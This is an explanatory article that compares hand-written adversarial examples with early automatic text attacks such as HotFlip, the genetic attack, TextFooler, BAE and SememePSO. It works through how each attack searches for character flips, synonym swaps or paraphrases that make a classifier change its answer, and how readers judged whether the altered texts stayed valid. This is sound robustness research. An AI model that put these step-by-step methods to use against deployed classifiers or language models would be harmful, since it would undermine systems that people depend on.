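# Human-written breaks compared with early automatic adversarial text attacks

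## What human-written breaks and automatic text attacks are

Adversarial testing of language software means designing inputs to cause errors in a system that does well on ordinary ones. Between about 2016 and 2021, some researchers wrote or edited sentences by hand to do this, while others built algorithms that altered a text bit by bit until the system's answer changed. Both groups usually targeted text classifiers or similar systems.

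A text classifier is a program that reads a text and picks one answer from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The correct answer attached to a text is its label. The classifier also returns a confidence, a number for how strongly it favours its answer over the others. A high-confidence answer can still be wrong. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) gave a news classifier a story about Soweto's centenary, and it chose "World" with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" in the story to a capital P made the classifier choose science and technology with 95% confidence.

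Sentiment analysis, the film-review task, means deciding whether a text is favourable. In natural language inference, the system gets a passage and a second statement and decides whether the passage makes the statement "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) phrased the choice this way for their crowdworkers in *Adversarial NLI*. Question answering about text usually means finding the answer in a supplied paragraph, and question answering about images means answering something like "What color is the tray?" from a photograph. Fact verification sorts a claim by whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or has too little evidence either way.

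The target models were small. The simplest counted words and short phrases. Convolutional networks scanned a few neighbouring words at a time, while recurrent networks, most often a kind called the LSTM, read a text word by word and kept a running memory. By 2019 a common target was BERT, a network that learns general patterns from a large body of text before it is trained for a particular task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) attacked a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and an LSTM with one layer of 150 units. Today's large language models are orders of magnitude bigger, so success rates from those years apply only to the models tested then.

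### From pictures to words

The idea came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a "hardly perceptible" change to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then gave a quick method for computing such a change. It moves every number in the image by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. The change is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J measures the error and ∇ₓJ, the gradient, is the slope of that error with respect to each input number.

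They explain why this works for a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the nudges together shift its output by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. In their demonstration, ε matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and that was enough to change a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture.

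Words can't be changed in such small steps. A photograph has many thousands of numbers that an attack can adjust slightly, but the short film reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked average 20 words, and no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) faced this problem in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their LSTM stored each word of a 10,000-word dictionary as 128 numbers, and the gradient pointed towards places where there was no word, so they chose the dictionary word that lay most nearly in the right direction. By changing about 9 words in reviews averaging 71, they got the model to misclassify all 2,000 reviews in its training set. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", which the model classified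 as positive. A reader would easily notice the change, and Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

An adversarial example is an input made to cause a model to give a wrong answer that a careful reader would not give. The definition includes a reader because a person has to check whether an edited text still has the same label. With images, a small enough change guarantees that the label still holds. But two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a review, while doubling a question mark does nothing to a question.

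### Two ways to make one

A break is an adversarial example that a person wrote or edited. An automatic attack is an algorithm that alters a text step by step until the model's answer changes.

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) explains the rules of a contest in which teams edited sentences to expose weaknesses in other teams' systems. Its example of a break changes "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" Both sentences are praise, but a crude classifier may have learned to associate "mad" with complaints. The organisers made up this pair as an illustration and did not report testing it. It still shows how a person writes a break, starting from a guess about what the system has failed to learn.

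*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates an automatic character flip with the question "What haL been the result of this publicity?" The system had a paragraph about several notorious cases of teacher misconduct. With "has" spelled properly, it gave the correct answer, "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". With "haL", it answered "teacher misconduct". A search of this kind looks for a letter that increases the model's error and uses no theory of language. Ribeiro and colleagues call the altered question nonsensical, which seems harsh, since most readers would take "haL" for a slip and answer as before, even if none of them would take it for normal writing.

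A character flip replaces one letter or symbol with another. A synonym swap replaces a word with one that an algorithm rates as close in meaning. A syntactically controlled paraphrase is a more ambitious edit, in which a program rewords a sentence to fit a chosen structure. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced these paraphrases as a source of attacks.

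The two film sentences also form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ in one small, identifiable way. If a system gets one right and the other wrong, that difference points to what it cannot handle. Ettinger and colleagues counted a system as broken whichever of the two it got wrong, even if it failed on the original sentence and succeeded on the edited one. This is a looser test than requiring a new sentence to fool the system, and it affects how to interpret the contest's scores.

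Attackers also differ in what they can find out about the target. A white-box attack uses the model's internal gradients, as *HotFlip* does. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, and each request for an output on a candidate text is called a query. Some black-box attacks need confidence scores as well as the model's answer. The method of Jin and colleagues uses these scores to check whether a swap has helped. It made about 166 queries per short film review against BERT, and about 4,400 per article on fake-news stories averaging 885 words. The crowdworkers in *Adversarial NLI* had at most five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds.

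Human writers could also use information from inside the model. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues had trivia enthusiasts write quiz questions while a screen showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that mattered most to its prediction. For their neural model, the highlights came from gradients. Some attacks combined human and automatic methods. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang generated distracting sentences by rule, then paid crowdworkers to fix the grammar and others to remove the bad sentences.

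### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the model's answer becomes wrong. Researchers normally start with texts that the model gets right. If an attack starts with 90 correctly classified reviews and makes the model misclassify 45 of them, its success rate is 50%. The rate doesn't account for whether the altered texts still deserve their original labels.

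An altered text is valid if its assigned correct answer is still right for a human reader. Jia and Liang made this a basic requirement for any adversary. Validity is easy to confuse with other qualities, which Morris and colleagues separate using a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" is ungrammatical. "Am I gonna compare thee" roughly keeps the meaning and grammar but sounds unnatural, because "Am I gonna" belongs to a different century from the rest of the line.

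None of these determines validity by itself. If the task is to classify passages as modern or early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the correct answer, as when a negative review loses a detail about the plot but remains negative.

Hand-written texts need checking as much as machine-made ones. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, the model's label differed from the one the writer intended on 29.7% of examples. Other people confirmed the writer's label and the model's error on only 18.3% of examples, so more than a third of the apparent successes were not confirmed.

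### Edits that should change the answer

Both "mad for" and "haL" leave the correct answer where it was. Plenty of useful edits don't. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, sorted their edits on exactly this point:

- An edit that should leave the answer unchanged: "She bought a bike" becomes "She purchased a bicycle".
- An edit that should change it: "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee".

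A model shows oversensitivity when it changes its answer even though the correct answer has not changed. It shows insensitivity, which many papers call overstability, when it keeps its answer even though the correct answer has changed.

One influential case can reasonably be classed as either oversensitivity or overstability, though anyone counting failures across papers has to pick one. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a made-up quarterback, Jeff Dean, to a paragraph about the Super Bowl, and a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Judged by outcome, this is oversensitivity, because the system's answer changed although the correct answer did not. Jia and Liang judge it by cause and class it as overstability, because the system could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

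Researchers also disagree over whether edits that change the correct answer are adversarial. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes that usually alter the label, such as replacing two chow dogs with two cats in a true caption. They call the result almost the methodological opposite of adversarial examples, which they define as leaving the label unchanged. Their experts also did not target a particular model. The wider definition, any input made to cause an error that a careful reader would avoid, covers both kinds of edit when they target a model. It is better for comparing people with algorithms, because the narrow definition excludes cases where a model fails to change its answer when it should.

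### From 2016 to 2021

Papernot and colleagues attacked their review classifier in April 2016. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, the contest run by Ettinger and colleagues, and *HotFlip* followed in 2017. In 2018, Iyyer and colleagues and Ribeiro and colleagues generated paraphrases by machine, while people wrote the quiz questions of *Trick Me If You Can*. The synonym swaps of Jin and colleagues, the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, and the fact-verification contest FEVER 2.0 date from 2019. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) describes the contest's "break-it" phase, and according to *TMLab* (2019), one team's account of its entry, competitors could produce their misleading claims by hand or automatically. *Contrast Sets* and the critical re-examination by Morris and colleagues followed in 2020. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*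 (2021) reported that adding as few as three tokens (words or pieces of words) could shift an essay-scoring model's marks on about 99% of essays. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still includes typo attacks, which are among the simplest, on large language models.

Wallace and colleagues argue for using people to write attacks because programs struggle to alter a text without invalidating it. Automatic attacks therefore stick to simple changes and find only the failures that those changes can reach. Ribeiro and colleagues make much of the case for algorithms, which can search systematically through rewordings that a person would not think to try. Ebrahimi and colleagues add that an attacker with full knowledge of a model finds weaknesses that an attacker guessing from outside misses. These positions are compatible, and Wallace and colleagues themselves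 suggest training models to imitate the edits that people make.

They do disagree about three questions that experiments can settle. The first is whether the altered texts stay valid. If many machine-made texts no longer match their original labels, a high attack success rate means much less than it appears to. The second is whether people or algorithms fool the same system more often when they start from the same texts. Rates from different papers can't answer this, because the targets, the number of tries allowed and the checks all differ. The third is which failures each side misses. An algorithm could fool the system far more often than people do and still never produce a sentence like "I'm mad for this movie!"

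## The case for automatic search: character flips and synonym swaps

Writing breaks by hand is slow, because each guess about a classifier needs its own sentence, and it finds only the failures somebody thought of. A program can apply the same rules to a thousand reviews overnight. It can also find edits nobody would have a reason to try, such as changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about Soweto, which made a classifier label it as science news.

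The program can't try every altered version of a text. If a text has W words and each word has T possible substitutes, there are (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). Each word can stay as it is or become one of T others, and the unchanged text doesn't count. A 20-word review with ten substitutes for each word has about 7 × 10²⁰ altered versions. An attack therefore needs a way to pick the few dozen or few thousand versions worth testing.

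Yoo and colleagues describe every attack as a combination of four parts: a goal (usually any wrong answer), a kind of edit, constraints that rule out unacceptable edits, and a search method. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt published attacks from these parts in one software library. Anyone can now rerun the same attack on a new model, which is hard to do with a group of human writers. For example, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) used the library to run four attacks on the same 170 film reviews that it gave to people.

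### HotFlip: one gradient for every possible flip

*HotFlip* attacks classifiers that process text one character at a time. These classifiers store each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Changing an "a" to a "b" changes the entry for "a" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "b" from 0 to 1.

The gradient gives the slope of the classifier's error J, also called the loss, with respect to every entry in every list. Multiplying each slope by the size of the move gives an estimate of what a flip would do:

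estimated rise in J = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Here x_a and x_b are the entries for the old and new letters at the flipped position. The classifier runs forward once to get the loss and backward once to get all the slopes. The attack can then score any flip with one subtraction. Testing the flips directly would take a separate run for each, or nearly 14,000 runs for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

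Suppose a classifier has correctly labelled a story containing "a mood of optimism" as world news. The slopes below are invented.

| Flip | New word | Slope for new letter | Slope for old letter | Estimated rise in J | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d → P | mooP | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.4 | Yes |
| m → f | food | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | No |
| d → n | moon | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | No |
| m → b | bood | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |

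The attack uses "mooP" rather than "food" or "moon" because Ebrahimi and colleagues banned flips that produce a word in the vocabulary. A real word is more likely to change the text's meaning, whereas readers usually correct a non-word without much thought.

The estimate is rough because a slope is exact only for a tiny change, and a flip changes an entry from 0 to 1. The true rise for "mooP" might be 0.8 instead of 1.4. The attack can still work with rough estimates because it only needs a flip near the top of the ranking to be damaging.

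One flip often isn't enough. A greedy search would make the best flip, recompute the slopes for the altered text and make the best flip again. HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step. Suppose the beam width is two, and the two best first flips are "mooP", with an estimated rise of 1.4, and "opkimism" in place of "optimism", with 1.2. The attack recomputes the slopes for both texts. If the best second flip adds 0.3 after "mooP" but 0.8 after "opkimism", the totals are 1.7 and 2.0. A greedy search would have missed the higher total because it would have kept only the text with "mooP".

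A beam search of width b with a limit of r flips needs about b × r forward runs and as many backward runs. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a width of 10 and allowed changes to up to 10% of the characters. They treated insertions and deletions as chains of flips, since adding a letter shifts every later letter in the word. They also divided each chain's score by √(2N), where N is the number of flips in it, so that long chains wouldn't score higher just for having more flips.

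HotFlip's target was a classifier that combined a character-level convolutional network with a two-layer LSTM. The classifier was trained on 120,000 news stories in four categories and misclassified 8.27% of unaltered test stories. When limited to character flips, HotFlip succeeded 98.16% of the time. In a separate test that also allowed insertions and deletions, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories when success required 90% confidence in the wrong category. When success required only 50% confidence, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character story. Random character changes, which need no gradients, did worse.

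The classifier's internal representation of words helps to explain why single-character changes were so effective. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up the ordinary words closest to a few misspelled ones in that representation. The nearest neighbour of "loral", a misspelling of "local", was "moral", and that of "pas!t" was "pasturing". A reader would recover the intended word from the rest of the sentence, but the network had effectively replaced it with a different word.

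Automatic search took little enough computation that it could also be used for defence. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new flips throughout training and trained the classifier on the altered stories with their correct labels, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on random character changes cut it only to 95.63%. People could hardly write new examples for every batch of training data, so this defence requires an automatic attack.

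The method did much less well on whole words. The same subtraction can rank word swaps, but the best-scoring swap may be "good" to "bad", which changes the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore added constraints for a convolutional network that classified film reviews:

- The two words had to have a similarity above 0.8, measured between their word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together.
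- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
- The attack could not replace stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of", or swap one form of a word for another form of the same word.

With one or two swaps per review, only 41 examples met these conditions, or 2% of the reviews the network had classified correctly. In one of them, a hostile review called "enigma" a good name for an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" made the network classify the review as positive. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples were too rare to threaten a word-level model much. The gap between 98% and 2% partly reflects differences in the target and the number of edits, but it is an early sign of how much success rates depend on the constraints.

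*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) credits HotFlip's gradient estimate with making later methods work, including universal triggers (short phrases that cause errors when attached to many different texts). *White-to-Black* (2019) points out that HotFlip starts from scratch on each text, and addresses this weakness by training a second model on HotFlip's output.

### The genetic attack: a population of rewordings

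HotFlip requires the target's gradients, which an outsider usually can't get. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a black-box attack that relies on confidence scores instead. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and randomly changes the results.

The basic step is a routine called Perturb, which changes one word:

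1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. It finds the eight nearest words in a space of word vectors and drops any that lie further away than 0.5. Ordinary word vectors can put "good" close to "bad", because people use the two in similar sentences. Alzantot and colleagues used an adjusted set that pulls synonyms together and pushes opposites apart.
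3. It puts each remaining word into the sentence and scores the fit with a language model, a program that estimates how likely a sequence of words is. It keeps the best four.
4. It queries the target with each of the four and keeps the one that most increases confidence in the wrong answer.

The attack runs Perturb 60 times on the original review to create the first generation. Each version's fitness is the target's confidence in the wrong answer. Take the negative review "The plot is dull and the whole ending feels rushed", and suppose the target's confidence that it is positive is only 6%. With invented figures, a population of three might look like this:

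- "The plot is **drab** and the whole ending feels rushed": 29% positive.
- "The plot is dull and the whole ending feels **hurried**": 17% positive.
- "The **storyline** is dull and the whole ending feels rushed": 4% positive.

None of these versions has fooled the target, so the attack creates a new generation. It carries the best version over unchanged and fills the other places with children. It chooses parents with probability proportional to fitness, so the "drab" version has a 58% chance on each draw (29 out of 50), "hurried" has 34% and "storyline" has 8%. Crossover then builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. A child of "drab" and "hurried" could get both changes, "The plot is drab and the whole ending feels hurried", and reach 54% positive. Perturb then changes one more word in each child, and the attack repeats these steps for up to 20 generations.

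The genetic attack has an advantage over changing one word after another because it can combine useful edits from different versions of a text. Alzantot and colleagues tested this by comparing it with an attack that only applied Perturb repeatedly. On film reviews, the genetic attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words, compared with 52% and 19% for repeated Perturb.

Those figures come from an attack on an LSTM with 128 units and 90% accuracy on unaltered reviews, starting from 1,000 reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly. One successful attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" three times and made two milder swaps. The LSTM went from 78% confidence that the review was negative to about 60% confidence that it was positive. A person probably wouldn't have tried this, since "horrific acting" is at least as damning as "terrible acting".

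Alzantot and colleagues also attacked a small natural language inference model that was 83% accurate, and succeeded on 70% of 500 examples. The attack could edit only the second statement and change at most a quarter of its words, which allowed two swaps in a statement of average length (nine words). On a single graphics processor, a successful attack took 43.5 seconds for a review and 5 seconds for an inference example, so a thousand reviews would take about 12 hours.

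### TextFooler: the most important words first

Jin and colleagues wanted a simpler attack that needed fewer queries. Their method, TextFooler, ranks words by how much the target model depends on them and replaces the highest-ranked words first.

TextFooler measures a word's importance by deleting it and recording how far the target model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the model's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new answer. As an example with invented figures, suppose the model classifies "The plot is dull and the whole ending feels rushed" as negative with 94% confidence.

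| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" afterwards | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 62% | 0.32 |
| rushed | 78% | 0.16 |
| plot | 90% | 0.04 |
| ending | 92% | 0.02 |
| feels | 93% | 0.01 |

TextFooler discards the stop words ("the", "is", "and", "whole") and begins with "dull". It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in the same adjusted kind of vector space that the genetic attack uses. A part-of-speech filter then removes words that would not fit the grammar. Next, a separate program called the Universal Sentence Encoder converts the whole text into a vector before and after the swap, and TextFooler discards the candidate if the two vectors are too far apart. It queries the target only with the candidates that remain. If the similarity threshold is 0.84, five candidates for "dull" might fare as follows:

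| Candidate | Same part of speech? | Sentence similarity | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | Yes | 0.97 | 95% |
| tedious | Yes | 0.95 | 88% |
| drab | Yes | 0.93 | 71% |
| blunt | Yes | 0.79 | Not queried |
| bore | No | Not computed | Not queried |

No candidate changes the answer, so TextFooler makes the greedy choice, "drab", which lowers the confidence most. It moves on to "rushed" and tries three words that have passed the filters. "Accelerated" brings the confidence in "negative" down to 60%, "hurried" to 46% and "hasty" to 41%. Both "hurried" and "hasty" change the answer to "positive", so TextFooler now picks whichever keeps the text more similar to the original, regardless of confidence. If that is "hurried", the result is "The plot is drab and the whole ending feels hurried", which is still plainly a complaint. The attack used 17 queries: one for the original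 review, ten for the deletions and six for the candidates. It did not test whether "hurried" alone would have been enough.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each of seven datasets. They reported accuracy before and after the attack, so a larger drop in accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Target | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Long film reviews | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
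| LSTM | Long film reviews | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| BERT | Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| BERT | News categories | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| BERT | Natural language inference | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

For BERT on short film reviews, this works out to a success rate of about 87%. BERT was harder to fool than the older networks on every classification dataset, but the attack still succeeded on most texts. Some of the altered texts also fooled models that the attack had never queried. The inference examples built against BERT cut the accuracy of another model, ESIM, from its normal level in the high eighties to 54.6%.

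To check whether the ranking mattered, Jin and colleagues changed the same share of the text but picked the words at random. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the ranked attack. Yoo and colleagues found almost no difference on such reviews when their random-order search could continue until it ran out of words. With substitutes from word vectors, random order fooled BERT 17.6% of the time and ranking by deletion 17.0%. Ranking therefore seems to matter most when the attacker wants to make few changes.

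Jin and colleagues reported that their attack had a higher success rate than the genetic attack on the same tasks, including 99.7% compared with 97% for an LSTM on long film reviews. Morris and colleagues later attributed the difference to looser constraints. Under the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often but needed over 40 times as many queries.

The constraints are also less clear than they seem from the description. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum similarity between an old word and a new one, but according to the notes in TextAttack's reconstruction, the released code uses 0.5. The reconstruction also allows nouns and verbs to replace each other. For the sentence check, according to the notes, the original code mistakenly omitted dividing an angle by π, which made the check stricter. The threshold of 0.5 would have allowed two sentence vectors to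 be up to 90 degrees apart, but the error reduced that limit to about 29 degrees.

TextAttack's version runs the sentence check on windows of 15 words and skips shorter texts. It would have skipped the check for the ten-word review above, so "blunt" would have remained a candidate. The published algorithm has another gap because it compares each candidate with the current, already altered text. A series of small changes can each pass the check while the text drifts far from the original.

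### Better substitutes or better search

Later attacks tried to improve one or both parts. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to predict replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. A replacement can fit and still reverse the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "the food was good", so BAE also discards predictions that lower a sentence-similarity score too much or are a different part of speech from the original word.

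*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) presents SememePSO, which finds substitute words in HowNet. This dictionary tags each sense of a word with sememes, or minimal units of meaning, and SememePSO allows a swap if the two words have a sense with the same tags. It then uses particle swarm optimisation, in which each of 60 altered copies of the text changes at random while also moving towards its own best earlier version and the best version that any copy has reached.

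BAE's substitutes usually read better, but they didn't always make a stronger attack. When BAE could only replace words, it left BERT with 44% accuracy on short film reviews, while TextFooler left it with 31% in the same experiment. This replace-only version was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of the seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words predicted by BERT have little effect on a classifier built from BERT. A version that could also insert words reduced BERT's accuracy on the film reviews to 19%.

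SememePSO achieved higher success rates. Against BERT, it succeeded on 98.7% of long film reviews, 91.2% of short ones and 78.9% of inference examples. Against a bidirectional LSTM, the figures were 100%, 93.8% and 73.4%. HowNet gave it an average of 11 to 14 substitutes per word, while the other two sources compared gave about three. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", HowNet offered "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and more than 50 others. Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate. The substitutions would not change the sentiment label, but they do change the sentence's meaning, so they are synonyms only in a loose sense.

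Yoo and colleagues ran several search methods on the same sets of allowed swaps to separate the effects of the two. On short film reviews, a greedy search fooled BERT 20.6% of the time with substitutes from word vectors, 59.4% with those from WordNet (a thesaurus) and 78.6% with those from HowNet, though the accompanying constraints also differed slightly. Success rates varied little across search methods with word vectors (17.0% to 21.8%), but more with HowNet's longer lists, from 48.8% for random order to 82.4% for the particle swarm. A high success rate may therefore be due more to the number of swaps allowed than to the quality of the search.

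Better search also takes more queries. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, with substitutes from WordNet, ranking words by deletion fooled BERT 54.3% of the time with 238 queries per review. The particle swarm reached 74.9% but needed almost 29,000. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or when queries are tightly limited, and beam search or the particle swarm otherwise.

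### What the attackers' own readers found

All five teams checked validity by showing altered texts to people. Each team mainly asked some version of "What is the right category for this text?"

| Attack | Texts and readers | Correct label on altered texts | Correct label on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 600 news stories, half of them altered; at least three crowdworkers each | 85.7% | 87.5% |
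| Genetic | 100 altered film reviews; 20 volunteers | 92.3% | Not given |
| TextFooler | 100 film reviews and 100 inference examples; two native speakers | 92% and 85% (agreement with the label given to the original) | Not given |
| BAE, replacing words only | 100 samples from each of three datasets; three annotators | 84.3% to 85.2% | 90.3% to 95.7% |
| SememePSO | 200 altered film-review sentences per target; crowdworkers | 70.5% and 72.0% | 90.0% |

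HotFlip has the best result, a drop of less than two percentage points. This makes sense because readers can repair a misspelled word and most news stories contain many other clues to their category. The result shows that the labels still applied, which is narrower than Ebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that the flips rarely alter the meaning.

The last column matters for the word-level attacks because readers disagreed with the official label on 4% to 10% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks did not cause every error on altered texts. Without a figure for unaltered reviews, the genetic attack's 92.3% could mean almost no damage or a noticeable amount. SememePSO has a comparison with unaltered texts, and its drop of 18 to 20 points is large. Zang and colleagues found that altered texts were valid significantly less often than the originals for all three attacks they tested, with no significant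 differences between the attacks.

TextFooler's result also varied between studies. When Garg and Ramakrishnan tested it, their annotators gave the correct sentiment for only 79.1% to 83.1% of its texts. That study used different reviews and a different target from Jin and colleagues' study, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that the 92% figure depends on the test conditions.

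Some teams had people judge similarity, grammar or naturalness as well as labels. Alzantot and colleagues had volunteers compare each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The team calls the average of 2.23 a small difference, although it is only just on the similar side of the midpoint. Jin and colleagues' judges rated the grammar of film reviews at 4.01 out of 5 after the attack, down from 4.22. When asked if the two versions were similar (scored as 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), they gave film reviews an average of 0.91 and inference examples 0.86. On one of the BAE datasets, annotators rated naturalness at 4.26 out of 5 for the originals, 3.91 for BAE and 3.17 for TextFooler. Outside researchers later judged both meaning and grammar more harshly.

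Jin and colleagues reported some of their attack's failures. One swap replaced "show" with "testify" and produced "One man testify the ransom money to the other". The two words are close in one sense, but not the sense used in that sentence. Another problem affects inference in particular. If a passage mentions a kid running, then "a kid is running" is definitely correct. Changing it to "a girl is running" makes the right answer "neither", so a model that switches to "neither" is correct. This may partly explain why readers agreed on fewer inference examples than film reviews.

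Zang and colleagues relaxed the genetic attack's limits on word distance and sentence fit, and its success rate against BERT on short film reviews rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. However, the share of successes that readers judged valid fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 49 valid successes per 100 attacked reviews before the change and 47 after it, so the attack found no more real errors with the looser limits.

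### Automatic search since 2025

Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) used TextFooler to evaluate a new defence, and *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) ran it on BERT and two other models with at most 250 million parameters.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) also develops genetic search further, choosing substitutes by their fit with the four words on either side of the gap. In the best case, its attack cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE left it at 27.6%. The attack also changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and did not limit how far the meaning could change, so some of the gain may come from looser constraints, as it did for TextFooler.

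In a larger change, language models can now write the edits. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several of them together to produce natural-sounding altered texts and tests these on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which has about 600 times as many parameters as the BERT model that Jin and colleagues attacked. This kind of attack can reword a whole text, whereas a synonym swap keeps the original sentence structure.

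## The case for automatic search: paraphrasing whole sentences

Hardly anyone would type "haL", so a system that fails on it might still handle real questions well. But "What's been the result of this publicity?" is an ordinary question. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the contraction and the misspelling both led the same question-answering system to give the same wrong answer, "teacher misconduct".

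Synonym swaps read better than misspellings, but they don't change the structure of the sentence. Iyyer's lecture slides, *Paraphrase generation* (2020), compare two sentences credited to Ettinger and colleagues: "Doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this American drama" and "American drama doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this". The sentences use the same words in a different order, so synonym swaps couldn't turn the first into the second, yet the slides show a model labelling one positive and the other negative.

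In 2018, two teams built programs that reworded whole sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues used machine translation to find small, natural changes and turned them into general rules. Iyyer and colleagues trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen structure.

### Translating out and back

Ribeiro and colleagues looked for rewordings that keep a sentence's meaning but change the model's answer, which they call semantically equivalent adversaries. To find them, a program needs a supply of rewordings and a way to score how well each one keeps the meaning. Translating a sentence into another language and back provides both.

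The paraphrase model came from Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*. The simplest version translates an English sentence into one French sentence and translates that back. Anything the French sentence leaves out is then lost. Mallinson and colleagues therefore keep several French translations, F₁, F₂ and so on, and combine them each time the program chooses the next English word w:

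P(w) = Σᵢ P(Fᵢ | x) · P(w | words so far, Fᵢ)

Here x is the original sentence, and P(Fᵢ | x) is the weight of translation Fᵢ. Suppose two translations have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and "film" is the next word with probability 0.5 given the first and 0.2 given the second. The combined probability of "film" is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41. The model can also average these probabilities over several languages. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words gives P(x′|x), the probability of paraphrasing x as x′.

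This probability agrees moderately well with human judgement. When Mallinson and colleagues computed it by translating through German and Czech, its correlation with people's similarity ratings was 0.53 on 26,455 pairs of words and short phrases, compared with 0.41 for an older score based on phrase tables.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained their own translators for Portuguese and French. Because a translator also learns what normal English looks like, its probabilities penalise awkward wording as well as changes in meaning. But the raw probabilities aren't comparable between sentences, so the team divided by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

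S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

Slides from a talk by Ribeiro and colleagues show why the division matters.

| Original | Paraphrase | Probability | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good movie | Good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| Good movie | Good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Good movie | Great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Good | Good | 0.70 | 1 |
| Good | Great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Good | Excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

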